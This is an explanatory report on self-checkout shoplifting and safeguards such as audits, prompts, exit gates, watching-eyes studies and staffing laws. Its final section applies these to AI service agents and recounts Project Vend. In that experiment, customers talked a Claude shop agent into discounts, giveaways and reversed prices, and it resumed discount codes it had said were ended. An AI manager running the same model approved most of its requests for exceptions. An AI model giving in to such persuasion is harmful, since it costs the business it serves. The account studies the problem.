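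### What a rescan audit finds

Scan-and-go customers pack their goods in the aisles, away from any scale or overhead camera, so shops rely on rescan audits. Just before payment, the system stops some customers and alerts an employee to check a few of their items. If the employee finds an unscanned item, they may rescan the whole basket or ask whether the customer would like to add it to the bill. Software usually picks whom to stop, based on signs such as earlier failed audits, long gaps between scans or many cancelled items.

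The 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss compared these partial audits with full ones at a single grocer.

| | Partial audits | Full audits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 1 |
| Number of audits | 17 million | Nearly 20,000 |
| Choice of customers | Usually by software | Random |
| Baskets with an error | 2.88% | 43.4% |
| Estimated net loss, as a share of scan-and-go sales | 0.31% | Up to 4.68% |

The five companies had scan-and-go sales of just over €6 billion. They would have lost about €19 million of that at the lower rate and about €280 million at the higher rate. The higher rate is probably an overestimate, because Beck seems to have scaled it up from the partial audits, but the gap in error rates is still very large. If the software is any good at choosing suspicious customers, audits of those customers should find errors more often than random audits do, but they found them less often.

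The partial audits found errors only about 7% as often as the full ones. Checking only a few items explains part of this gap. An employee who checks five items from a trolley of 100 has a 5% chance of finding a single unscanned item, and a 23% chance of finding at least one if five are unscanned. But most baskets are smaller. The average trip came to about €43, or 17 items at €2.50 each, and five random checks among 17 items would find a single unscanned one 29% of the time, which is well above 7%.

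Some of the remaining difference arises because the full audits counted items that customers had scanned twice as errors, and a partial audit rarely reveals these. The grocer that did full audits may also have had more careless or dishonest customers than the other four companies. In partial audits, employees may check whatever lies on top of the trolley, or avoid the items most likely to cause an argument.

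A company that trusts its partial audits will think scan-and-go loses 0.31% of sales, less than the 0.44% that customers left unscanned at fixed self-checkouts, and may expand the system for that reason. But customers who leave items unscanned can learn from experience that these audits usually miss them. Suppose a customer leaves one item unscanned on every trip, staff audit 12% of trips, and 6.6% of those audits find the item. Staff will catch this customer about once in 125 trips, or nearly two and a half years of weekly shopping. Over that time they will audit the customer 15 times and find nothing 14 times. The customer may then fear audits less than someone who has never had one.

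The shop could catch the same customer equally often by fully rescanning one basket in 125. A full rescan takes longer, but the shop would disturb far fewer people and get a more accurate estimate of its losses. One retailer in the study wanted to move towards fewer, more thorough audits.

Better information can also improve a partial audit. Some systems show the employee a list of the scanned items in order of price, which makes it easier to notice when a steak in the trolley isn't near the top of the list. Others flag weighed goods with identical weights, or more than three bags of carrots. Beck had no figures on whether these lists help, and named the reliability of partial audits as a question for future research.

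Audits also depend on knowing who the customer is. One retailer let anyone pick up a scanner, and another required a loyalty card but accepted any address. At the second retailer, a customer who failed an audit could get a new card with a clean record. Some retailers audit every customer's first trip, which teaches people how to use the system and shows them that someone may look in their bags.

### Why most alarms don't concern a thief

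Even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who aren't stealing. For example, 30 of 1,000 transactions at a fixed self-checkout might contain a missed scan, with a fifth of these deliberate. A camera system might catch 90% of missed scans and wrongly flag 5% of all other transactions. These numbers are invented, although 30 missed scans per 1,000 transactions is within the range that Hopkins found.

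| | Transactions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate missed scan | 6 | 5.4 |
| Accidental missed scan | 24 | 21.6 |
| Nothing missed | 970 | 48.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75.5 |

The system raises about 75 alarms. In 27 of them the customer has missed an item, but only about five involve a thief. If staff treated every alarm as theft, they would wrongly accuse about 70 people.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the share of missed scans that are deliberate. Even if 80% were, the top of the retailers' range, only about 22 of the 75 alarms, or three in ten, would concern a thief. Better cameras can't fix the problem either. If a fifth of missed scans are deliberate, 24 of the 30 alarms raised by a perfect detector would be for honest mistakes.

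Repeated alarms are much better evidence of theft than a single alarm. Suppose that the six thieves leave something unscanned on every visit, and that the other 994 customers set off alarms at random. A customer with one alarm has a 7% chance of being a thief. The chance rises to about 50% if the next visit also sets off an alarm, and to 93% after a third in a row. Real customers don't fit these assumptions, since most thieves don't steal every time and an honest person who always buys the same awkward item may set off an alarm every week. The shop also has to recognise the customer each time.

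After a single alarm, asking the customer to check for unscanned items is better than accusing them, because checking takes an honest customer a few seconds and lets a dishonest one scan the item and pretend they had missed it by mistake.

### Prompts and the 80% figure

Hopkins's 2026 study for ECR Retail Loss compared several safeguards. The University of Leicester summarises the results, which don't all measure the same thing.

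| Safeguard | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen prompt | Over 80% | Cases in which customers corrected themselves after a prompt |
| Screen showing customers on video | 12% | Fall in losses |
| Missed-scan detection | 9% | Fall in losses |
| Exit gates | 28% | Fall in walkaways at one retailer |

The 80% applies only after a prompt has appeared, as The Grocer makes clear. It excludes missed scans that the system doesn't notice, so it isn't the overall cut in losses. In the example above, the system would prompt 27 of the 30 customers who missed an item. If 80% of those customers corrected themselves, the shop would recover about 22 of the 30 items, or 72%. If the system caught only half of the missed scans, the shop would recover 40%.

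The effect on the shop's total losses is smaller still. Missed scans made up 9.5% of stock loss in Beck's video data, so preventing 72% of them would reduce the total by about 7%. A 9% fall in all store losses would require preventing nearly every missed scan. Either missed scans made up a larger share of losses at the retailers Hopkins studied, or the 9% refers only to losses at self-checkout.

The university doesn't specify which losses fell, and this affects how much a shop can expect to save. At the supermarket with sales of €20 million, losses rose by €29,000 to €163,000 after it installed self-checkouts. A 9% cut in all its losses would save about €15,000 a year, but a 9% cut in only the extra €29,000 would save less than €3,000. For the video screens, the equivalent figures are about €20,000 and €3,500. A shop can't add the two percentages together, because the same customers may respond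 to both the screens and the prompts.

A false alarm can't lead to a correction, because a customer who has scanned everything has nothing to correct. If over 80% of all prompts led to a correction, the detector in the example could raise at most seven false alarms per 1,000 transactions, not 48. Either current systems are far more accurate than the example assumes, or the 80% figure covers only prompts where an item had been left unscanned.

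Suppliers make similar claims. Everseen, which sells missed-scan detection, reports in *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) that its prompt clears over 80% of missed scans without staff. Everseen also gave a research grant for an earlier study in the same series, ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2023). The 2026 figure may still be right, but the match is not independent confirmation if both numbers come from the same shops.

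Suppliers often fund research in this field. According to ECR Retail Loss, the self-checkout maker NCR helped pay for Beck's 2018 study, and Checkpoint Systems, which sells security tags, helped fund the group behind it. This funding is unlikely to explain Beck's main finding, since NCR had little to gain from evidence that its machines increase losses. Supplier funding is a bigger concern when a study reports which equipment reduces losses.

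Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that most self-checkout loss comes from ordinary people's mistakes. The high rate of self-correction seems to support this, but prompts also work on thieves, who have good reason to scan an item once prompted. The rate therefore can't show how many customers made mistakes and how many were stealing. Hopkins recommends that shops make accuracy easier instead of trying to read customers' intentions, which avoids the question.

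Prompts are weak against people who cheat regularly. Someone who leaves a €2.50 piece of cheese unscanned, and scans it only if prompted, gets it free one time in ten when the detector catches 90% of missed scans. That gains them 25 cents per attempt on average, with no penalty when they are caught. They also learn which movements the camera misses. A shop could limit this by counting prompts for each loyalty account and sending an employee over after several, if customers use their accounts.

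Walkaways need a different prompt. Some are accidents, especially when a contactless payment fails without the customer noticing. In the 2025 survey by ECR Retail Loss, several of the 18 retailers had added louder sounds or a message telling customers they hadn't paid yet, and some used coloured lights to show that a payment had gone through.

The machine can cause the confusion. In *Self-Checkout Loss*, Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) point out that some tills print a slip when a card payment fails, and that it can look like a receipt to anyone watching. The "design fatigue" they describe resembles the annoyance that drives Taylor's frustrated swipers. They also propose showing each scanned item as a large picture, so that customers notice mistakes and attendants can compare the screen with the bag from a distance. The idea is cheap and sensible, but it came from a short design project,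 not a trial.

### Customers on camera

A screen that shows customers their own image may deter theft by reminding them that a camera is recording, which can make theft seem riskier. It also makes them look at themselves, which may make it harder to ignore what they are doing. In 2018, Beck found no evidence on whether such screens affected losses. Hopkins's 12% figure is therefore useful, but the university doesn't mention a comparison with similar shops that had no screens.

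That comparison matters because losses may have been falling anyway. Everseen notes that executives at several large American chains, including Kroger and Target, told investors in early 2026 that lower shrinkage was helping their profits, so some of the 12% may not be due to the screens.

Retailers may also choose the shops with the worst losses for a trial. Some of those shops will have had an unusually bad year and will improve the next year whatever the retailer installs. An effect that appears in the first months may fade. Siebenaler's thesis cites a warning from Hoffman and colleagues that people may respond less to being watched once they learn that misbehaviour has few consequences. Customers could come to ignore a screen that nobody monitors for the same reason.

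### Exit gates

An exit gate can stop someone who presses "pay" but doesn't pay from leaving with a full trolley. In the most secure version, the customer scans a code that the till prints only after payment. That should stop almost all walkaways except those by people who slip out behind another customer, so a 28% fall looks small. The retailer's gates may have opened without proof of payment. In the 2025 survey, retailers were still listing gates that open only after payment among their plans.

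Even a secure gate doesn't check whether the customer has scanned everything. Someone who pays for a packet of chewing gum and has an unscanned €40 joint of beef in the same bag still gets a valid code. Some customers could therefore switch from walkaways to missed scans, which are less conspicuous.

The same retailer reported that store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. The fall in walkaways can't explain most of this. Retailers in the 2025 survey typically put walkaways at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, and self-checkouts take about 41% of all sales. At those rates, a 28% fall in walkaways would save 3 to 8 basis points of total sales.

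The rest could come from people who used to push a trolley straight out past the tills or hide goods in a coat, and who now find the exit harder to use. Everseen, drawing on the 2026 study, adds that cancelled receipts fell by 30%. But the improvement is also larger than the average rise in losses in the year after shops introduced self-checkout, which was 26 basis points in Everseen's account of the study. Gates are unlikely to remove more loss from an ordinary shop than self-checkout added, so perhaps this retailer had unusually high losses or changed other things at the same time.

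Everseen also gives the saving as $4,300 a week, or about $224,000 a year. If that is the same saving as the 30 to 40 basis points, the average shop involved had annual sales of $56 million to $75 million, roughly three times those of the €20 million supermarket. A smaller shop would save less from each set of gates. Retail Customer Experience reports that the study itself described gates, video screens and missed-scan detection as promising, and recommended more rigorous measurement of losses and return on investment.

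### Faces and eyes on the screen

If customers behave better in front of a person, a picture of a person might have some of the same effect. Siebenaler tested this in the NCR-supported Abertay thesis, in two experiments with 91 people at a simulated self-checkout. Participants thought they were testing a barcode reader. They scanned two rows of groceries alone in a room and expected to keep the change from £10 for each row.

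Participants could cheat in several ways during the task. For some goods, the screen listed three weights, all below the one printed on the packet, and choosing either of the two lowest counted as cheating. They could also enter too few apples, write down too much change, or accept a £1 voucher they hadn't earned.

In the first experiment, 44 people saw a drawing of a shopping bag with eyes, the same bag with only a logo, or no picture. Eye-tracking showed that people shown the bags noticed them. Fewer people cheated in front of the eyes than in front of the logo, but neither group differed significantly from those who saw no picture. People who saw the eyes also claimed significantly more change than either of the other groups, the opposite of what Siebenaler had predicted.

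The second experiment compared a realistic woman, a simple figure with arms and a head, and a logo with eyes, using 47 new participants.

| | Result with the realistic woman |
|---|---|
| Acts of cheating per person | 1, against 1.75 with the logo |
| Number of people who cheated | No significant difference |
| Change claimed | No significant difference |
| Undeserved vouchers accepted | No significant difference |

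Cheating was lower with the picture of the realistic woman than with the logo on only one of the four measures, and it wasn't significantly lower than with the simple figure on any of them. If the measures were independent and the pictures had no effect, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The experiment had no group without a picture, so the woman may have reduced cheating or the logo may have increased it.

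The voucher was a poor test of cheating in any case. The screen told participants that they were due £1 off for spending over £10, and Siebenaler acknowledges that they may not have realised that taking it was cheating. An honest customer at a real till would probably take it too.

The journal version, *Honesty, social presence, and self-service in retail* (Siebenaler, Szymkowiak and colleagues, 2019), reports that the results partially supported the hypotheses and calls for more research on the mixed findings. The New Daily was less careful, telling readers that simply adding a face to the screen reduces the risk of people stealing.

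The idea that pictures of eyes alone might make people more honest goes back to an experiment with an honesty box in a university tea room. In 2006, Bateson and colleagues alternated pictures of eyes and flowers above the box. Siebenaler reports that people paid about three times as much in the weeks with eyes. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* describes later studies which found that such pictures reduced littering and bicycle theft on a campus.

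Other researchers have struggled to repeat the effect. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* describes an experiment in which 355 people decided how much money to give to someone else. The sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as big as that in a similar earlier study, but eyes made no difference. Participants whose choices were public felt more observed but didn't give more either, so perhaps no kind of observation would have increased giving in this experiment. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* also found no effect on online gifts to charity.

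Giving to charity is different from stealing, though, and the evidence on bad behaviour is more favourable. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour. But individual results conflict, and *“Watching Eyes” Triggers Third-Party Punishment* cites a study by Cai and colleagues in which eyes did not reduce dishonesty.

According to *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, pictures of watching eyes seem to have less effect where people already have a good chance of being watched, and where they are likely to be anonymous. A self-checkout area has cameras, an attendant and other shoppers, and few of the people there know the customer's name, so a picture of eyes probably adds little. It costs almost nothing to try, but relying on one instead of working cameras would be risky.

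### Appeals to honesty

Shops can also ask customers to be honest. Some retailers in Beck's study were considering asking scan-and-go customers to tick a box before paying to declare that they had scanned everything. The best field evidence on such appeals comes from Austria, where publishers sell newspapers from bags on the street and customers drop coins into a locked box.

Pruckner and Sausgruber (2009), in *Honesty on the Streets*, put one of three messages on unstaffed newspaper bags with payment boxes in two towns. The first gave only the price, 60 cents. The second added that stealing a paper was illegal, and the third thanked the customer for being honest. To keep customers anonymous, the researchers left one paper in each bag and came back every 40 to 60 minutes to check whether it was gone and what was in the box. People took 120 papers over six days.

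| Message | Paid nothing | Average payment by those who paid | Average per paper taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 67.5% | €0.16 | €0.05 |
| Price and legal warning | 66.7% | €0.15 | €0.05 |
| Price and thanks for honesty | 63.4% | €0.38 | €0.14 |

Thanking people for their honesty more than doubled what payers gave, but the share who paid nothing hardly changed. Pruckner and Sausgruber conclude that the appeal affects only people who already care about being honest. Even when the message included thanks, the publisher received less than a quarter of the price. The size of the increase among payers is uncertain because it is based on only 28 people, 13 who saw the price alone and 15 who saw the thanks.

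Taylor's switching swipers, who ring up grapes as carrots, are the closest self-checkout equivalent to people who put 15 cents in the box. An appeal to honesty might therefore reduce this kind of cheating more than it reduces walkaways, although nobody appears to have tested that in a shop.

The legal warning probably failed because it wasn't enforced. The publisher hadn't monitored payments since the early 1980s, and Pruckner and Sausgruber knew of nobody fined since then. Customers had no reason to think that a sentence on a plastic bag meant enforcement had resumed. Signs about prosecution at a self-checkout may be equally ineffective if regular customers know that nobody checks.

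In a separate survey, researchers watched the boxes from a distance, questioned customers after they had walked away and secretly matched their answers to what they had paid. People who said they cared what others thought of them were 14 percentage points more likely to pay something, even though they had no reason to think anyone would find out. Of all 402 customers observed, 61% paid something, compared with 34% in the experiment. The two groups aren't directly comparable because the survey took place on Sundays, when the paper contains more and the bags were full. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some customers had noticed them standing nearby.

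## Putting staff back, and what it costs

If screens and messages don't reduce cheating enough, a shop can bring back some of the staff it removed. The smallest step is to give each self-checkout attendant fewer machines to watch. A shop can also post guards, or limit how many items customers may take to the machines so that full trolleys go to a cashier. Some chains have removed the machines from their worst-affected shops.

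### How many machines one person can watch

Beck surveyed 6,170 attendants at nine retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia for ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). Of these attendants, 59% usually worked alone.

| Machines | Lone attendants who had this many | Attendants who thought they could manage this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 28% | 53% |
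| 5 to 6 | 34% | 31% |
| 7 to 8 | 22% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 16% | 6% |

Five or six machines was the most common workload, but more than half of the attendants thought they could manage no more than four.

Cutting the number of machines may help less than these answers suggest. Only 47% of attendants with four or fewer machines said they could monitor them all, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. Four busy machines in a shop that sells a lot of wine may need more attention than eight quiet ones.

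These are the attendants' own judgements, and a single retailer supplied half of the answers. 96% said extra staff would be effective, but attendants have an interest in asking for more colleagues. When they could pick only one measure, 37% chose more staff, 16% better-designed machines and 14% checks at the exit. They ranked scales among the least effective technologies, whereas the 93 retailers in ECR Retail Loss' global survey ranked scales first and better selection and training of attendants second. Attendants have to deal with the scales' false alarms, which may explain the difference.

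Training has become shorter. In the 2011 survey, two-thirds of attendants had received at least a day of training. By 2022, a quarter had received none or weren't sure, and 60% of the rest had received half a day or less. Among trained attendants, 42% said they could monitor every customer, compared with 24% of the others. Trained attendants also reported less misuse, and Beck suggests that they may deter it. But people who worked at the machines only at busy times were less likely to have been trained, and they would probably see more misuse and find it harder to cope even with training.

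### Present but not watching

Much of an attendant's work has nothing to do with theft. In Beck's survey, 62% of attendants said age checks came up many times an hour, and 56% said the same of alerts from the scales. When they ranked their duties, 55% put helping customers first and 18% preventing misuse. One worried that "as soon as I turn my back" to help someone, other customers might be slipping things into their bags.

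Suppose that an attendant has n machines and that each needs b minutes of help an hour. The time left to watch each machine, in minutes an hour, is

(60 − nb) ÷ n = 60/n − b.

The table uses invented values of three minutes of help per machine in a quiet hour and six in a busy one.

| Machines | Watching time per machine, quiet hour | Watching time per machine, busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
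| 6 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 4.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 12 | 2 minutes | None |

In a quiet hour, an attendant with twelve machines has a sixth as much time to watch each one as an attendant with four. In a busy hour, twelve machines need 72 minutes of help, so customers wait and the attendant has no time to watch the machines. This fits the survey, in which 38% of attendants said they could cope only when the shop was quiet and another 25% said they couldn't cope at all.

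An overloaded attendant may still deter some thieves, but customers can see when the attendant is busy helping someone else. Thieves are then less likely to be challenged, and probably feel less discomfort about being seen.

Scan-and-go adds to the overload if the attendant at the fixed machines also has to do rescan audits, which at some retailers cover 60% or more of a customer's goods. Beck expects attendants to cut audits short when customers are waiting at the fixed machines, and suggests separate staff for each system.

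### Guards and tags at Tesco

Surveys of attendants can't show whether extra staff reduce theft. The best causal evidence on added security comes from Tesco, a large British supermarket chain that brought in more guards and tagged more goods, with a lot of publicity. In *Crime Prevention Through Private Actors* (2026), Braakmann and Croft used Greater London crime records to compare streets near a Tesco with two sets of control areas, before and after the security increase. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in crime in the control areas from the change near Tesco, so a citywide rise or fall in theft doesn't distort the result.

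Braakmann and Croft found a statistically significant decrease in shoplifting, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but statistical significance doesn't indicate how large the decrease was. Changes in reporting are also less of a problem than usual, because extra guards would probably catch and report more thieves, which would hide part of any real decrease.

Displacement is a bigger concern, because thieves who avoid Tesco may steal from another shop instead. Suppose monthly thefts near Tesco fall from 100 to 90 while thefts in a control area of the same size rise from 100 to 110. The method would estimate that the new security prevented 20 thefts. But if five of the control area's thefts moved there from Tesco, both areas would have had 105 thefts without the security, so it prevented only ten overall, reducing the total from 210 to 200. This is why it matters that Braakmann and Croft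 also examined other supermarkets and shops.

Other security measures do displace crime. Faggio (2022), in *The Impact of Business Improvement Districts on Crime*, studied areas of England and Wales where businesses pay jointly for extra local services. Crime fell by 10 or 11 offences a quarter after a district was set up, with a stronger effect on shoplifting, but some crime moved to neighbouring areas.

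The Tesco study tested added security, not the removal of self-checkouts. Tesco introduced more guards and more tags together, so we can't tell how much the guards contributed, and the publicity alone may have deterred some thieves. A guard by the door is also more likely to stop someone carrying out unpaid whisky than someone ringing up grapes as carrots.

Guards can be understaffed too. One security guard wrote in the New Statesman (2026) that cost-cutting had reduced the staff on their shift and left them to face an incident alone.

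### The Walmart in Shrewsbury

A Walmart in Shrewsbury, Missouri, is a popular example of what happens when a shop removes its self-checkouts. Police calls there fell 64%, from 509 between January and May 2024 to 183 in the same months of 2025, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Walmart reverses course on self-checkout in some stores* (2025). Arrests fell by more than half, and the police chief thanked Walmart for removing the machines.

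But Walmart was already replacing the machines in April 2024, according to RetailWire's *Walmart Missouri Store Swaps Self-Checkout for Traditional Lanes* (2024), so the "before" period includes about six weeks without them. If removing them caused the whole fall in calls, the comparison understates the effect. At the 2025 rate of 37 calls a month, about 55 of the 509 calls would have come in those six weeks. The remaining 454 would have come in the other three and a half months, or 130 a month, and the real fall would be 72%. Monthly figures for 2024 would show whether calls dropped in April.

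Other things could have caused the fall in calls. The shop decides which thefts to report, so a new manager who reported only larger ones could also have reduced the number of calls. A shop without self-checkouts also has no attendants or till cameras looking for missed scans, so staff may notice fewer thefts. And if early 2024 was an unusually bad period for this store, calls would probably have fallen anyway.

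Theft figures can change a lot without any change at the tills. Before Long Beach, California, regulated self-checkouts, police there recorded 417 shoplifting cases in the early months of 2023, 819 in the same period of 2024 and 753 in that of 2025 (Modica, 2025, *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*). If a whole city's count can nearly double in a year, a single shop with no comparison group is weak evidence. Shrewsbury's fall is still large enough to justify a trial in which a chain removes the machines from randomly chosen shops and measures stock losses as well as police calls.

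### Why other chains have cut back

Walmart cited feedback from customers and staff, shopping patterns and local business needs when explaining why it removed the Shrewsbury machines, but didn't cite theft. It gave similar reasons when it brought cashiers back to a Philadelphia store in March 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Walmart’s rollback of self-checkout continues. This time in South Philadelphia*, that store was the only one of the city's five Walmarts to switch, and it kept a few machines for delivery drivers.

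Other chains have been more open about losses. CBS News' *Walmart joins other big retailers in scaling back on self-checkout* reports that Dollar General, a discount chain, removed self-checkout machines from the 300 stores where shoplifting was worst. Costco, which sells only to members, added staff around its machines after finding that non-members were using other people's cards. It believed self-checkout had contributed to its higher shrinkage in 2023.

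Dollar General also limited customers to five items at its remaining machines, and Target set a limit of ten after a trial in 200 stores. Target said its limit was meant to speed up checkout, but a retail analyst told CBS News that theft was the main reason for such restrictions across the industry.

Item limits reduce losses partly by moving sales to cashiers. Suppose a limit cuts the machines' share of sales from 41% to 20%, and the shop loses 0.44% of the sales that go through them. The limit would save about 9 basis points of total sales, or €18,000 a year at a supermarket with annual sales of €20 million, before counting cashiers' wages and mistakes. A limit also makes expensive walkaways less likely, since ten items at €2.50 each cost €25, compared with €88 for the average walkaway. It does little to stop customers from leaving an expensive item unscanned among a few cheap ones.

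These decisions suggest that the machines cost some shops more than they save, but the companies mostly acted in selected stores. None appears to have published its losses before and after the change.

### Staffing laws

Some American cities now require shops to keep a minimum number of staff at self-checkout. Long Beach's rule, which took effect in September 2025, requires one employee for every three machines and limits customers to 15 items. Rosenquist and Stilley (2026) report in *From Long Beach to Providence* that two other Californian cities, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, adopted almost identical rules in 2026.

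There was little evidence behind the Long Beach rule. City manager Modica told the council that the city had no local data showing a rise in theft at self-checkouts. Supporters argued that self-checkouts account for nearly half of all malicious losses in retail, which seems to reverse a finding from ECR Retail Loss. Retailers in its global survey estimated that 48% of self-checkout losses were malicious, and that self-checkouts caused at most 23% of unexplained store losses. By those estimates, malicious self-checkout losses make up at most about 11% of unexplained store losses.

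A year later, ten of 13 store managers and company representatives said they had closed their self-checkout lanes completely, and the other three had restricted theirs, according to a city memo described by Donegan (2026) in *Monday Morning Coffee*. The managers and representatives also reported longer queues, and some chains said the rule made them warier of opening new shops in the city. Union representatives said the rule had lightened workers' loads and made shops safer. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the memo's findings don't include theft measurements.

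Wages help explain the closures. A shop with six machines needs two attendants under the rule. If two cashiers could serve as many customers as the six machines, the shop would save no wages by keeping the machines open. The 15-item limit makes this more likely because it sends customers with larger baskets to cashiers. The rule was meant to improve supervision of self-checkouts but can lead shops to close them, so any fall in theft in Long Beach would mostly show the effect of the closures.

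The Rhode Island General Assembly passed the first statewide law, the *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), in June, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires grocery stores to run one staffed till for every three self-checkouts between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Anyone monitoring the machines must have no other duties, but the law doesn't limit how many machines that person may watch. A shop with six self-checkouts could comply by opening two staffed tills out of sight of the machines.

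The fines are also low. A first violation brings only a warning, and later ones cost four hours of a clerk's wages a day, up to $500. A shop that runs one staffed till too few all day saves 12 hours of wages, so paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. This advantage is temporary, because a shop that still hasn't complied 30 days after notice of a violation also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

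California's Senate passed a weaker statewide bill in June 2025, which would require at least one staffed till whenever self-checkout is open. An Assembly committee postponed its hearing on the bill that August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB442* (2025). Rosenquist and Stilley still listed the bill as pending in mid-2026. An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that enforcing it would cost in the low millions of dollars a year.

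New York City's bill would require one employee for every three machines and set a 15-item limit (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 729*, 2026). It went to committee in March 2026 and was still pending in the middle of the year. In October, a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three machines (Hughes, Local News Matters, 2026).

Costa Mesa plans to review its rule in 2027 (City of Costa Mesa, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*, 2026). If shops there and in similar cities without a rule shared data on their stock losses, the review could measure the rule's effect on theft much better than another survey of managers could.

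### Wages and queues

Whether extra staff pay for themselves depends on how much a business loses through its machines. At the supermarket with sales of €20 million, the working estimate is that self-checkout adds €29,000 to €44,000 a year to shrinkage. If an attendant costs €15 an hour and the shop opens 12 hours a day for 360 days a year, a second attendant would cost €64,800 a year. That is more than the shop would save even if the attendant prevented all the extra loss.

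| Extra cover | Cost a year | Share of a €29,000 loss it must prevent | Share of a €44,000 loss | Share of a €100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All day | €64,800 | More than all | More than all | 65% |
| Four busiest hours | €21,600 | 74% | 49% | 22% |

The €100,000 figure comes from Beck's rule and is probably too high for an average shop, but it may suit one with serious theft. On these numbers, adding a second attendant only during the busiest hours makes more sense for most shops, and that is also when attendants say they can't cope. The calculation leaves out any aisle theft a second attendant might deter and the time customers would save by waiting less for help.

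Removing the machines costs more, because the shop then needs enough cashiers to serve everyone. Customers with small baskets may have to queue behind full trolleys, and people buying a pregnancy test lose the privacy of self-checkout, which some of them had chosen even though it was slower. But some customers would be happier. Yanliu Huang, a marketing professor who co-wrote a 2024 study that found self-checkout can hurt customer loyalty, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people often feel entitled to service and are less satisfied when they have to do the work themselves.

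### Accusations and abuse

More staff can also mean more accusations. In the earlier camera-system example, only about five of 75 alarms involved a thief. With an extra attendant, the shop has time to follow up more of the other 70. Attendants in Beck's survey thought, on average, that 51% of self-checkout losses were deliberate, so they may be too quick to suspect the customers they approach.

A false accusation can cost a shop far more than a missed scan. If a wrongly accused customer who spent €40 a week never comes back, the shop loses €2,080 in sales a year. At a 25% gross margin, it loses €520 in profit, as much as from 208 missed scans at €2.50 each. One attendant seemed to understand the problem and asked for "more training on how to approach without accusing".

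Approaching customers is also risky for staff. In Beck's survey, 32% of the attendants who answered the question said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly in their self-checkout area, and only 11% said it never happened. Weekly abuse was much more common among those who worked there every day (44%) than among those who worked there less often (15%), perhaps only because they met more customers. Attendants with more machines also reported more abuse. Overload may cause some of this abuse, but large shops with many machines may have more difficult customers anyway.

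The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, a Harvard study of over 14,000 workers at 135 large American service companies, examines how self-checkout, understaffing and rude customers are related. It points out that a smaller workforce wouldn't be a problem if the machines reliably replaced cashiers. But when the machines fail or raise false alarms, the remaining workers have to fix them and calm the customers, who may also be angry about being accused of theft. Companies that cut too many cashiers may therefore leave the rest with more work and more hostility from customers.

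Attendants in Beck's survey described two main triggers for abuse, and extra staff would affect them differently. Customers get angry when they wait too long for help, and another attendant would shorten the wait. They also get angry when staff catch them with unpaid goods, which might happen more often with another attendant watching. A shop can limit the second kind of abuse by having the extra person mainly help customers and keep the area in view.

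## Which safeguards work for AI service agents

Safeguards around an AI service agent can replace most of what a cashier did, but the evidence that they stop abuse is uneven. Some comes from deployments, where real people ask an agent for real goods, and some from simulations, where a language model plays the customer. The weakest evidence is inferred from shops and laboratory experiments, whose findings may not apply to conversations with an agent.

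| What the cashier did | Possible replacement | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the goods | Checks against company records | Deployment and simulation |
| Used discretion | Limits on what the agent may grant | Deployment |
| Remembered repeat offenders | Named accounts and limits on retries | Mostly shops |
| Witnessed the customer and noticed oddities | Review of a sample of transcripts | Deployment and shops |
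| Was a person the customer would have to deceive | Prompts to correct a claim | Shops |
| Called for help | Referral to a person | Deployment |

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees.

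That June, Anthropic reported that customers had talked Claudius into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the objection and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Some of its losses involved no abuse by customers, because Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost.

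Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic made it look up prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, became its manager and had to approve financial decisions. Loss-making weeks became rare, but changes in concessions to customers were mixed after the manager was added.

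| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Anthropic gives only the relative changes, so the total the shop gave away could have risen or fallen. A discount costs the shop part of the price, while a refund or credit costs all of it. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2, 20 free items, 20 refunds and 10 credits, and that each free item, refund and credit was worth $10. The total would have risen from $700 to $940 after the changes. If the shop had started with only five refunds and five credits, the total would have fallen from $500 to $390. Some of the refunds may also have gone to customers with a fair complaint.

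The AI manager refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the manager may have been a hindrance, partly because both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss one bad request in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred when their errors are independent, but still one in ten when the same stories fool them both. Andon Labs' founders recalled in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that the manager started out strict but would agree to an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation.

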